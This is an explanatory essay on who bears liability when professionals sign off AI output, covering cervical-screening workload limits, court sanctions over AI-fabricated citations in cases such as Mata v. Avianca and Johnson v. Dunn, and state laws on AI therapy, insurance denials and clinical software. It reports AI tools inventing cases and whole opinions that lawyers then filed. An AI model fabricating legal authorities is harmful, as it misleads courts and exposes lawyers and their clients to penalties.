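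The same approach now extends to AI. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives the instructions for a system that picks out suspicious cells and displays them in a gallery. The gallery isn't ranked, so the user has to look at every image. Hologic tells laboratories to set each user's workload limit individually.

Hologic's own study shows why one number may not suit every laboratory. Across four laboratories, staff using the AI identified 81.5 per cent of the slides with high-grade abnormalities or cancer, compared with 74 per cent using a microscope alone, although they raised more false alarms. But at one laboratory, the detection rate for abnormalities of any grade fell from 93.2 to 87.7 per cent with the AI.

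New York has had a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an accurate and experienced worker. In August 2026, the state proposed raising the standard limit to 100, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). This proposal is the clearest recent change to a limit on human review of machine-screened results, though workers new to machine-assisted screening would still have their limits reassessed every three months for the first year.

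### Who sets the pace?

The Pap rule makes the laboratory responsible for the workload. In most other work, the employer sets the pace and the professional has to keep up or complain. ProPublica and Capitol Forum reported on other reviews at Cigna, where dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do these cases properly in that time.

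Some states have intervened on behalf of pharmacists, who must check prescriptions before patients receive them. Since 2022, California has prohibited chain pharmacies from setting quotas for individual pharmacists and technicians, such as a number of prescriptions to fill. A chain can still measure a whole pharmacy's revenue. The law also doesn't guarantee pharmacists any time to check, so a chain can create much the same pressure by scheduling too few people.

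North Carolina's pharmacy rules prohibit pharmacists from dispensing drugs at a rate that endangers the public, and prohibit pharmacies from allowing it. This makes the employer answerable too. But it is harder to prove that a rate is dangerous than that it exceeds a numerical limit such as 100, and a regulator might not act until a patient has been hurt.

In a malpractice case, a heavy workload is usually a weak defence for the radiologist, who is expected to give each patient competent care. In many US states, the patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence in setting an impossible quota. The patient would have to show that the hospital should have known the pace was unsafe and that a slower reading would probably have found the tumour.

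Computer records could help with the first point, because they often show when a radiologist opened a scan and signed the report. If the whole department averages 40 seconds per report, the hospital will struggle to claim it thought its radiologists were checking the scans properly. If one radiologist averages 40 seconds and the rest take five minutes, the records are evidence against that radiologist.

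Lawyers have a professional duty to limit their workloads so that they can handle each matter competently, under American Bar Association model rules that most states have adopted in some form. In 2006, the association applied this duty to public defenders, advising those with too many cases to ask their supervisors for relief and, if necessary, ask the court for permission to withdraw. A self-employed lawyer can limit their workload by taking fewer clients, but an employee who refuses to sign 160 AI drafts a day may be risking their job.

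## Why do courts hold lawyers answerable for AI-drafted filings?

A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. US judges hold lawyers to that certification whether or not AI drafted the filing, and they have penalised lawyers who hadn't used the AI tool themselves and didn't know that a colleague had. Penalising the signer is mostly fair when the error is an invented case, because anyone with a legal database can discover within minutes that the case doesn't exist. It is less clearly fair when the signer trusted a supervisor's work, when the draft misdescribes a real case, or when the error came from a research tool sold to lawyers.

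### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most filings in civil cases in federal trial courts. A lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that the filing's factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Penalties range from a reprimand to paying the other side's legal fees, and may not exceed what is needed to deter repetition.

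Good intentions are not a defence. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a publisher accused a competitor of copying its directories. As proof, it listed ten entries that it said contained errors planted to catch copiers. A judge's law clerk spent an hour checking them and found that nine contained no error. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require proof of bad faith and upheld a penalty against the publisher, which had signed some of the papers itself.

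In 1989 the Supreme Court described this duty as the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility" and held that judges could penalise only the lawyer who signed, not the law firm. Since a 1993 amendment, firms must normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations, but the signer remains answerable too, even if a colleague or a program did the research.

Professional ethics rules add duties of competence and supervision. In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. Competent lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a program's summaries against a sample of contracts may not need to read every other contract it summarises.

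The supervision duty requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and its supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them. So a firm's leaders can be at fault even if someone else signed the filing.

### From Mata to Johnson v. Dunn

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the airline's request to dismiss the case. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief without checking the research. Seven of the cases it cited did not exist, according to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a later appeals court decision. One of the invented opinions listed a real judge on its panel.

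When the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca filed what appeared to be the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge found that both had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

Two years later, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, unchecked AI research passed from one law firm to another. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to outline a brief. He sent the outline to lawyers at a larger firm, K&L Gates, without telling them where the research came from. They put the research into the brief without asking, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited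 cases did not exist.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle evidence disputes, emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not confirm. They deleted those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner admitted that the invented cases had almost persuaded him. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 but did not penalise any individual lawyer for what he called a "collective debacle". He also threw out the briefs and refused the client's requests for documents, although he said she was clearly not at fault.

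Of these three cases, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, brought the heaviest individual penalties. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for a former head of Alabama's prison system. His supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and five were false. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, the partner who led the group, had let Cranford put Lunsford's name on both motions, although he had only skimmed one and had not read the other.

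Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give a copy of her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. She thought the fines in earlier cases had been too small to deter anyone. She rejected the firm's argument that real cases supported the same legal points, calling that support "a stroke of pure luck".

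The judge released Butler Snow itself, partly because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, which these were. Under that rule, the firm would have shared responsibility unless the circumstances were exceptional. The judge instead had to rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, so she looked at the firm's own behaviour. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required permission to use it for research. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and none was fabricated.

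### The decisions of 2026

In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 for a reply brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, mostly about real cases. Hersh, the only lawyer to sign the brief, was appealing against a penalty that a lower court had imposed on another lawyer at her firm for failing to investigate a client's claims. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod concluded that Hersh had used AI to write much or all of the brief and had checked none of it. Elrod also based the order on Hersh's lack of candour, because Hersh at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and mentioned AI only when the court asked.

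A month later the Sixth Circuit imposed much larger penalties in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a set of appeals over an incident at a fireworks show. The lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court ordered each to pay $15,000 and held them jointly responsible for their opponents' legal fees on appeal and double costs. The court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations, and it did not need to. The excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026) concern false statements about the law and the record, regardless of how the lawyers came to make them.

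Other courts went beyond fines. In *Payne v. State* in May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order. A database of such cases lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on AI. In August, a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

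A New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI-generated citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A penalty that ends the case also falls on the client, who may not have known how the lawyer did the research.

### How common is this?

The usual source for the scale of the problem is the database that includes *Payne*, which belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so the total tripled in under ten months.

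Charlotin's list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, typically fake citations. An accusation by the other side is generally not enough, though he makes some exceptions. The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that no court linked to AI.

Lawyers account for a minority of the entries. Of the 50 most recent in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers in private practice or similar roles, and the rest included a judge and an arbitrator. Nine of the 18 lawyer entries list a payment, from $1,000 to $17,200. In February 2026, Elrod counted only 239 US cases involving lawyers.

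The rise doesn't prove that penalties fail to deter. Many more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and opponents and judges now know to look for invented cases. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers drafted with AI, which the database can't show.

### Do courts need a special rule for AI?

After *Mata*, many judges issued their own orders requiring lawyers to disclose that they used AI, certify that they checked its output, or both. In New York, Judge Vernon Broderick requires any party who prepares a filing with generative AI to disclose this and provide a certification (Yeary, 2026). *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California in San Diego, introduced a form for this purpose, available since January 2026.

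The federal trial court for western North Carolina went further, requiring a certification with every brief that nobody used AI to prepare it, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The order exempts AI built into standard legal research services such as Westlaw and Lexis, although those tools can also invent cases.

The Fifth Circuit considered a court-wide rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Judges, professors and practising lawyers submitted thirteen comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court abandoned the proposal in 2024 and instead reminded lawyers to check their work.

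The case against special rules is that they duplicate Rule 11. A lawyer who has already certified a reasonable inquiry takes on no new duty by signing a second certificate. Lawyers who appear before many judges must also track many different orders, and can break one without misleading anybody. Now that AI is part of ordinary research software, disclosure rules could put the same notice on nearly every filing, and judges would learn little from it.

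In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) examines whether Rule 11 can deter AI hallucinations and argues for amending it. One reason to amend the rule is that it concerns whether existing law supports a legal argument, and does not explicitly say that every cited case must exist. A lawyer might cite an invented case for a sound legal point, as the firms in *Lacey* and *Johnson* said their lawyers had largely done, though the judges rejected that excuse. *Johnson* also showed that the rule has a gap for motions about evidence.

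Several states adopted their own rules in 2026. The Florida Supreme Court now requires anyone who signs a filing to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The court also cancelled the disclosure and certification orders that local courts had issued (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). The rule took effect on 15 June (NY Daily Record, 2026).

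New York's rule took effect two weeks earlier. Lawyers there don't have to disclose that they used AI, but they must independently check that filings contain no fabricated material, according to LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require independent checks of AI-generated evidence as well as citations, and threaten penalties that could end a case. In November, a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was working on a verification rule, according to Couloumbis's *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (2026).

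Some federal courts have moved in the same direction. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit required human review of all filings that use AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) calls this step unprecedented for a federal appeals court. Even within the Fifth Circuit, the trial court for eastern Texas has a verification rule. It originally applied only to people representing themselves, but the court extended it to lawyers in October 2025 after seeing more unchecked filings, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

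A national rule could replace this patchwork. In *Rules Suggestion* (2026), Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposes adding language like Florida's to Rule 11, partly to prevent more orders from individual judges who see a gap in the rule. Her own court had recently issued such an order. The federal civil rules committee was due to consider her proposal in October 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*.

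Nobody has shown that any of these rules reduces the number of false citations. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that courts don't collect the data needed to find out. Florida's approach still seems better than a disclosure rule, because it makes the lawyer certify the fact the judge cares about, and the judge doesn't have to determine which software the lawyer used. But it doesn't give lawyers more time or a better way to check.

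### When is the blame fair?

The liability sink argument is weak for invented cases, because a lawyer can catch them by looking up the citations. As Manasco wrote of Cranford, even a spot check would quickly have revealed the problem. Lawyers also usually choose whether to use AI, while a doctor may have no choice if the hospital has built it into its records system. Riana Pfefferkorn analysed Charlotin's data for Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, and found that most of the lawyers involved worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers may be short of time and money, but few have an employer telling them to approve AI drafts.

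Signers who trusted a colleague are harder to judge, and courts have treated them quite differently. Manasco cites two earlier cases of this kind, *Wadsworth v. Walmart* and *Versant Funding v. Teras*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a November 2026 decision from Delaware in which the signer was a local lawyer working with lawyers from elsewhere.

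| Case | Who trusted a colleague | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | LoDuca, who signed Schwartz's brief | Shared a $5,000 fine |
| *Wadsworth* (2025) | Two lawyers who let a colleague add their names to motions they hadn't seen | $1,000 fine each |
| *Versant* (2025) | A local lawyer who took no part in the drafting | A fine, in a case where fines were $500 to $1,000 |
| *Lacey* (2025) | K&L Gates lawyers who used another firm's outline | No individual penalty; the firms paid |
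| *Johnson* (2025) | Cranford, who filed his supervisor's additions | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
| Delaware (2026) | A local lawyer who received the brief at the last minute | Found in violation of conduct rules, but not fined |

Of the three lawyers, Cranford has the best claim to sympathy. He didn't know ChatGPT had been used, and the citations came from his direct supervisor, whose additions he didn't normally check. Lunsford told the judge he wouldn't have expected Cranford to check them. It takes some confidence for a lawyer to check a supervisor's citations. Reeves asked the judge not to punish his colleagues for his mistake, but the judge gave all three the same penalty.

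There is a good reason to hold Cranford answerable anyway. All three lawyers named on the motion assumed that the citations were sound or that someone else would check them, so none of them did. A personal duty is meant to prevent this, and Cranford could have checked the five citations in very little time. But that doesn't mean he deserved the same penalty as the supervisor who had added them. Butler Snow told the judge that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify a filing even if a senior lawyer sends it to them. The firm was responsible for giving that instruction, yet it was not penalized.

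Misstatements of real cases take longer to catch than invented cases. Elrod observes that AI errors now often involve misquoting or misdescribing real cases. Hersh's brief cited a decision as reversing a penalty when the court had upheld it. If confirming that a case exists takes one minute and reading the relevant passage takes ten, a brief with 27 citations, like the one in *Lacey*, takes 27 minutes to check for invented cases but four and a half hours to check for misdescribed ones.

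Four and a half hours is still a reasonable amount of work for a brief that could decide a case, and lawyers had to read what they cited long before AI. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry. Manasco distinguished the misconduct she was punishing from minor typing errors and reasonable disagreements about what a case means. So a lawyer who reads a case carefully but misunderstands it should be safe from sanctions, while one who never opens it will struggle to show that the inquiry was reasonable.

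Paid research tools come closest to making lawyers liability sinks. Vendors sell them as an alternative to general-purpose chatbots, and many retrieve documents from a legal database and base their answers on them. The study that Yuvaraj cites found that these tools still produce false information, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision, as an example from practice.

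Formal Opinion 512 accepts that a tool designed for lawyers may need less checking, particularly if a lawyer has good experience with it. A lawyer who follows that advice could reasonably check fewer citations and miss a false one. Courts still penalise lawyers for errors attributed to such tools. For April 2026 alone, Charlotin lists a California lawyer who paid $1,001 over errors attributed to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and two others, in California and New York, who each paid $2,500 over cases attributed to LexisNexis tools. These attributions may come from the lawyers, who have an interest in blaming a respected product.

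In all three cases at least one citation was fabricated, so the lawyer could have caught it by looking it up, often in the same vendor's database. That makes it fair to hold the lawyer answerable to the court, but it may not be fair for the vendor to bear no liability. If a tool repeatedly invents cases, its vendor can fix it for every customer, while each lawyer can only catch errors in their own filings.

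None of the penalties described here fell on a vendor, and no vendor is publicly known to have reimbursed a lawyer for one. Rule 11 allows judges to penalise only a lawyer, law firm or party, so a judge could not use the rule to make the vendor pay, even if the judge thought the software was mostly to blame. The lawyer would have to recover the money from the vendor separately, and the vendor's contract may rule that out.

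## What do laws demand of licensed professionals who supervise AI?

Rule 11 applies to a lawyer who signs a filing, whatever software drafted it. A growing number of US states have written AI rules for therapists, doctors and health insurers. Some of these laws ban AI from the core service, some let professionals use it if they supervise it, and others regulate the product directly. Several states now penalise companies that sell AI therapy to the public. But a company that sells its tool to a professional usually has no duty under these laws to make the output accurate. The professional has to review the output, and none of the laws sets a minimum review time.

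### Keeping AI out of the therapy session

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, divides a therapist's work into three categories. Administrative support includes scheduling and billing. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes and analysing anonymised data. Therapeutic communication is any interaction meant to diagnose, treat or address a client's mental health concerns, even a few words of reassurance.

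Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. If the tool records or transcribes sessions, the client must first consent in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

AI may apparently still draft a treatment plan, because the Act prohibits this only "without review and approval by the licensed professional". If a program reads a therapist's notes and proposes exposure therapy for a client's panic attacks, the therapist can adopt the proposal after reviewing it, but the program can't discuss it with the client. The Act doesn't define review, so a therapist who skims the plan for ten seconds and clicks "approve" has arguably complied.

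The Act also allows AI only where the professional "maintains full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use associated with the system". This comes close to writing the liability sink into law. A therapist can check a session note against their own memory, but has no practical way to check what happens to the client's data on a vendor's servers.

The clause sets a condition for using AI, and the Act doesn't give clients a new right to sue, so the clause's direct effect is on the therapist's dealings with the state regulator. A vendor's lawyer could still cite the clause to argue that the therapist had accepted liability for the whole loss. It is hard to predict how a court would treat that argument, since the clause doesn't mention the vendor's liability.

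The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) goes further, barring professionals from using AI at all in providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks, but they must "independently review the accuracy" of anything it generates for billing records or session notes. Nevada's law covers psychiatrists, whereas Illinois excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional.

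Reviewing session notes is one of the more realistic kinds of sign-off, because the therapist was in the room and knows roughly what the note should contain. Doctors in a similar position removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes. But a therapist who checks eight notes at the end of the day will remember the sessions less well.

### Regulating the chatbot

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) puts the duties on the chatbot's supplier and does not require a clinician to approve anything. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would think they can.

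The supplier must make the chatbot disclose that it is not human before a person first uses it, after any seven-day gap in use, and whenever the person asks. The supplier may not sell users' messages or use them to choose which other companies' products to advertise.

These duties concern honesty and privacy, and a chatbot that gives bad advice could satisfy all of them. Utah uses an incentive to address quality. According to ETO AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), suppliers that keep a detailed compliance policy gain an affirmative defence, which they have to prove. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot. Those therapists are on the loop, since they judge the product as a whole and don't sign off on individual conversations.

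### The therapy laws of 2026

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Tennessee prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Maine treats selling AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Rhode Island's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also bars licensed providers from using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions.

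Unlike the Illinois Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* lets AI take part in therapeutic communication if the therapist, the client and the AI all interact in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards doesn't count. A therapist who is present can correct a harmful suggestion before the client acts on it. But the therapist has to stay for the whole session, so the arrangement saves little or no time.

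Colorado makes the therapist responsible "for reviewing any outputs", a narrower duty than in Illinois, where the therapist is responsible for the outputs themselves. A Colorado therapist who carefully reviewed a note but missed an error has arguably done what the law requires.

Colorado's law also provides that "nothing in this section" makes a therapist liable for defects attributable to the AI's developer or deployer. This gives therapists limited protection against becoming liability sinks, because the section deals with misleading claims about AI, and a client who sues for malpractice would rely on other law. The same provision leaves the developer's own liability to existing consumer protection law.

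Vermont's legislature considered language like Illinois's and dropped it. As introduced, Vermont's *H.816* (2026) would have required professionals to "remain legally accountable for any use of artificial intelligence" in their services. The final version requires them to review and approve any mental health services for which they use AI. It also directs a state advisory council to report by 15 January 2027 on whether to regulate further.

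The penalties differ a good deal. The Tennessee figures come from Dear Hueman (2026), a website about AI.

| State | Consequence for the professional | What the company must not do | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Discipline by the licensing board | Offer or advertise AI as professional mental health care | Penalty of up to $15,000 per violation |
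| Utah | None | Hide that the chatbot is AI, or misuse users' data | Fine of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Tennessee | None for using AI tools | Present AI as a qualified professional | Penalty of up to $5,000 per violation; individuals can sue |
| Colorado | Discipline by the licensing board | Present AI as a therapist or its equivalent | Consumer protection law |
| Vermont | Discipline for unprofessional conduct | Offer services that no professional provides, outside approved research | Lawsuits by the state or individuals |

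A fine doesn't necessarily help the person who was harmed. In Illinois, fines go to the licensing department, and in Nevada, penalties go into the state's general fund. In Utah, however, a court can order a supplier to hand over money it made by breaking the law and can direct that money to injured users.

In each of these states, the company's duties depend mainly on what it offers or claims to offer the public. A vendor that sells note-taking software to therapists and describes it accurately faces almost no legal risk under these statutes if the notes are wrong.

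### The bill that California's governor vetoed

A 2026 California bill, AB 2575, would have addressed the liability sink more directly than any of the therapy laws. It concerned clinical decision support, software that advises health workers about individual patients. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an amended version would have stopped a company that developed or deployed such software from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between the first party's fault and the injury.

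In the misread chest scan example, the vendor could not have escaped liability by arguing that the radiologist's failure to correct the draft broke that link. The patient would still have had to prove a case against the vendor and could still have sued the radiologist.

The bill would also have protected health workers who overrode the software. National Nurses United (2026), whose California affiliate sponsored the bill, argued that companies should not be able to "scapegoat" the worker. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition of physician, hospital and insurer groups objected that the bill would let workers override the software "without review or supervision". In the same letter, the coalition assured legislators that health care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility".

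The coalition's safety concern was fair, because a nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert can kill a patient. But it is hard to insist that professionals are fully responsible while objecting to their authority to disagree with the AI. A hospital could reconcile the two by reviewing overrides promptly and accepting responsibility when it reverses one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Newsom objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. He didn't discuss the ban on the superseding cause defence. Many other states introduced bills on AI liability, but none had passed in 2026 when Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) appeared.

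The same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, a therapy bill that had passed the state Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results.

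He did sign AB 1979, which prohibits health facilities from letting AI independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Facilities must also take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software advises them. Licensing boards will enforce AB 1979 from January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026). As Bihorac points out, the bill doesn't settle what happens to a clinician who resists a system that the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

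SB 503, which Newsom also signed, is an exception to the general lack of duties on vendors. It requires developers as well as deployers to identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased results. A vendor whose program worked worse for one ethnic group, as in the insulin example, could therefore have to look for the problem before a doctor relied on the program.

### Who may deny an insurance claim?

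Laws on insurance decisions place the main duty on the company that employs the reviewer. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. AI may help process requests, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

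The law binds health insurers, including those that use AI through a contractor. They must ensure that the tool doesn't rely solely on data about groups of patients and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. They must also review its performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. Regulators can penalise an insurer that breaks these rules, and a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime. The software's vendor has no comparable duty, though an insurer that faces penalties has good reason to demand better software.

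It makes more sense to put the burden on the insurer than on the reviewing doctor, since the insurer chooses the software and sets the workload. Batch approvals like those alleged in the Cigna case would also be hard to defend under the law, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But the law doesn't specify how much consideration is enough, so an insurer that allowed 60 seconds per denial would have a stronger argument, even if a proper review took ten minutes.

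Other states chose different words for the human's role:

- Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas, in a 2025 law called SB 815, prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

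Adding a nominal reviewer may be enough to get around Nebraska's wording, as with the European rule on "solely" automated decisions. The Texas wording largely closes that loophole, but if a program recommends denial and a doctor agrees after reading the file, a court may have to decide whether the program partly made the decision.

Most of these rules do not protect patients from a wrong approval. That is usually reasonable, because a wrong approval tends to cost the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment.

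### Checking AI-written records in Texas

Texas SB 1188, most of which took effect in September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment based on a patient's record, as long as they supervise it. They must stay within the scope of their licence, tell patients that they use AI for this purpose, and review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards.

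The attorney general can seek civil penalties under the Act, ranging from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for knowingly using patients' information for financial gain. The Act also regulates how organisations store electronic health records, but it doesn't make the vendor of a diagnostic or note-taking program responsible for the accuracy of its output.

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each note would need 40 minutes a day to fulfill the duty to review every record. A doctor who skipped the check might never be caught, but any errors would remain in the records, where other doctors might rely on them.

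### The engineer's seal

Engineering has an older and stricter rule. An engineer who seals plans (stamps them as a licensed professional) must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. California defines this as independent control and direction of the design, using initiative, skill and independent judgment. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who only reviews drawings after others have prepared them has not been in responsible charge. Sealing such drawings is a forbidden practice that engineers call "plan stamping".

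Under California's regulations, the engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions made during the project. The answers must be detailed enough to show that the engineer made those decisions and knew enough to make them.

A similar test for AI would distinguish some kinds of sign-off that therapy and medical laws treat alike. A radiologist who read the chest scan before seeing the program's draft could explain why a shadow looked harmless, but one who only approved the draft could not. Colorado's requirement that a therapist take part in real time resembles responsible charge, while the Illinois requirement that a therapist approve a finished treatment plan is closer to plan stamping.

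A senior engineer can ask a junior why a beam is a certain size, or recalculate the load, but a radiologist can't question an image-reading program in the same way. Responsible charge of an AI system would have to mean control over what the program is used for, what information it receives and what happens to its answer. The professional would also have to work on the case before approving the result, which would remove much of the time saved.

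Responsible charge also does not make professionals less liable. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on some of the connections. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, lost his Missouri licence even though he had not personally checked the connection that failed. An appeals court upheld the revocation.

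But Gillum ran the engineering firm and had the authority to order a check, so the person punished under the rule could have prevented the collapse. A therapist who approves an AI-drafted plan may have authority over the plan but not over the software that drafted it.

### Patient safety or protection for professionals?

Supporters of the therapy laws argue that vulnerable people can mistake a chatbot for a qualified therapist. *SB 903* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, refers to "tragic outcomes" after chatbots purported to give therapeutic advice. Mario Treto, who heads Illinois's licensing department, says in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals".

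Licensing lets the state act on those concerns. A board can investigate a therapist, restrict their practice or revoke their licence, and the therapist knows this before treating anyone. A chatbot has no licence to revoke, though a state can fine its maker. A large company may treat a $10,000 fine as a cost of doing business unless the regulator counts each conversation as a separate violation.

Critics reply that the laws protect professionals from competition. Illinois was open about this aim. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law protects patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. All three sponsors of California's SB 903 were associations of professionals or providers, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). *AI regulation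 in Nevada*, by the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV), presents Nevada's law as a defence of both public safety and "the integrity of licensed professionals".

These groups have an interest in the result, but they may still be right about the danger, and therapists are well placed to notice when a chatbot has harmed a client. The suspicion of self-interest is stronger where a law restricts more than safety seems to require. Illinois prohibits a therapist from letting AI talk to a client even while the therapist watches and can interrupt. Colorado allows this, and the stricter Illinois rule doesn't seem to make clients any safer.

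Reduced access is a more serious objection. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. Whether the treatment is safe and effective is in dispute, but the shortage of therapists is real. Office of Senator Steve Padilla's press release *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which supports SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few providers. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait or no help.

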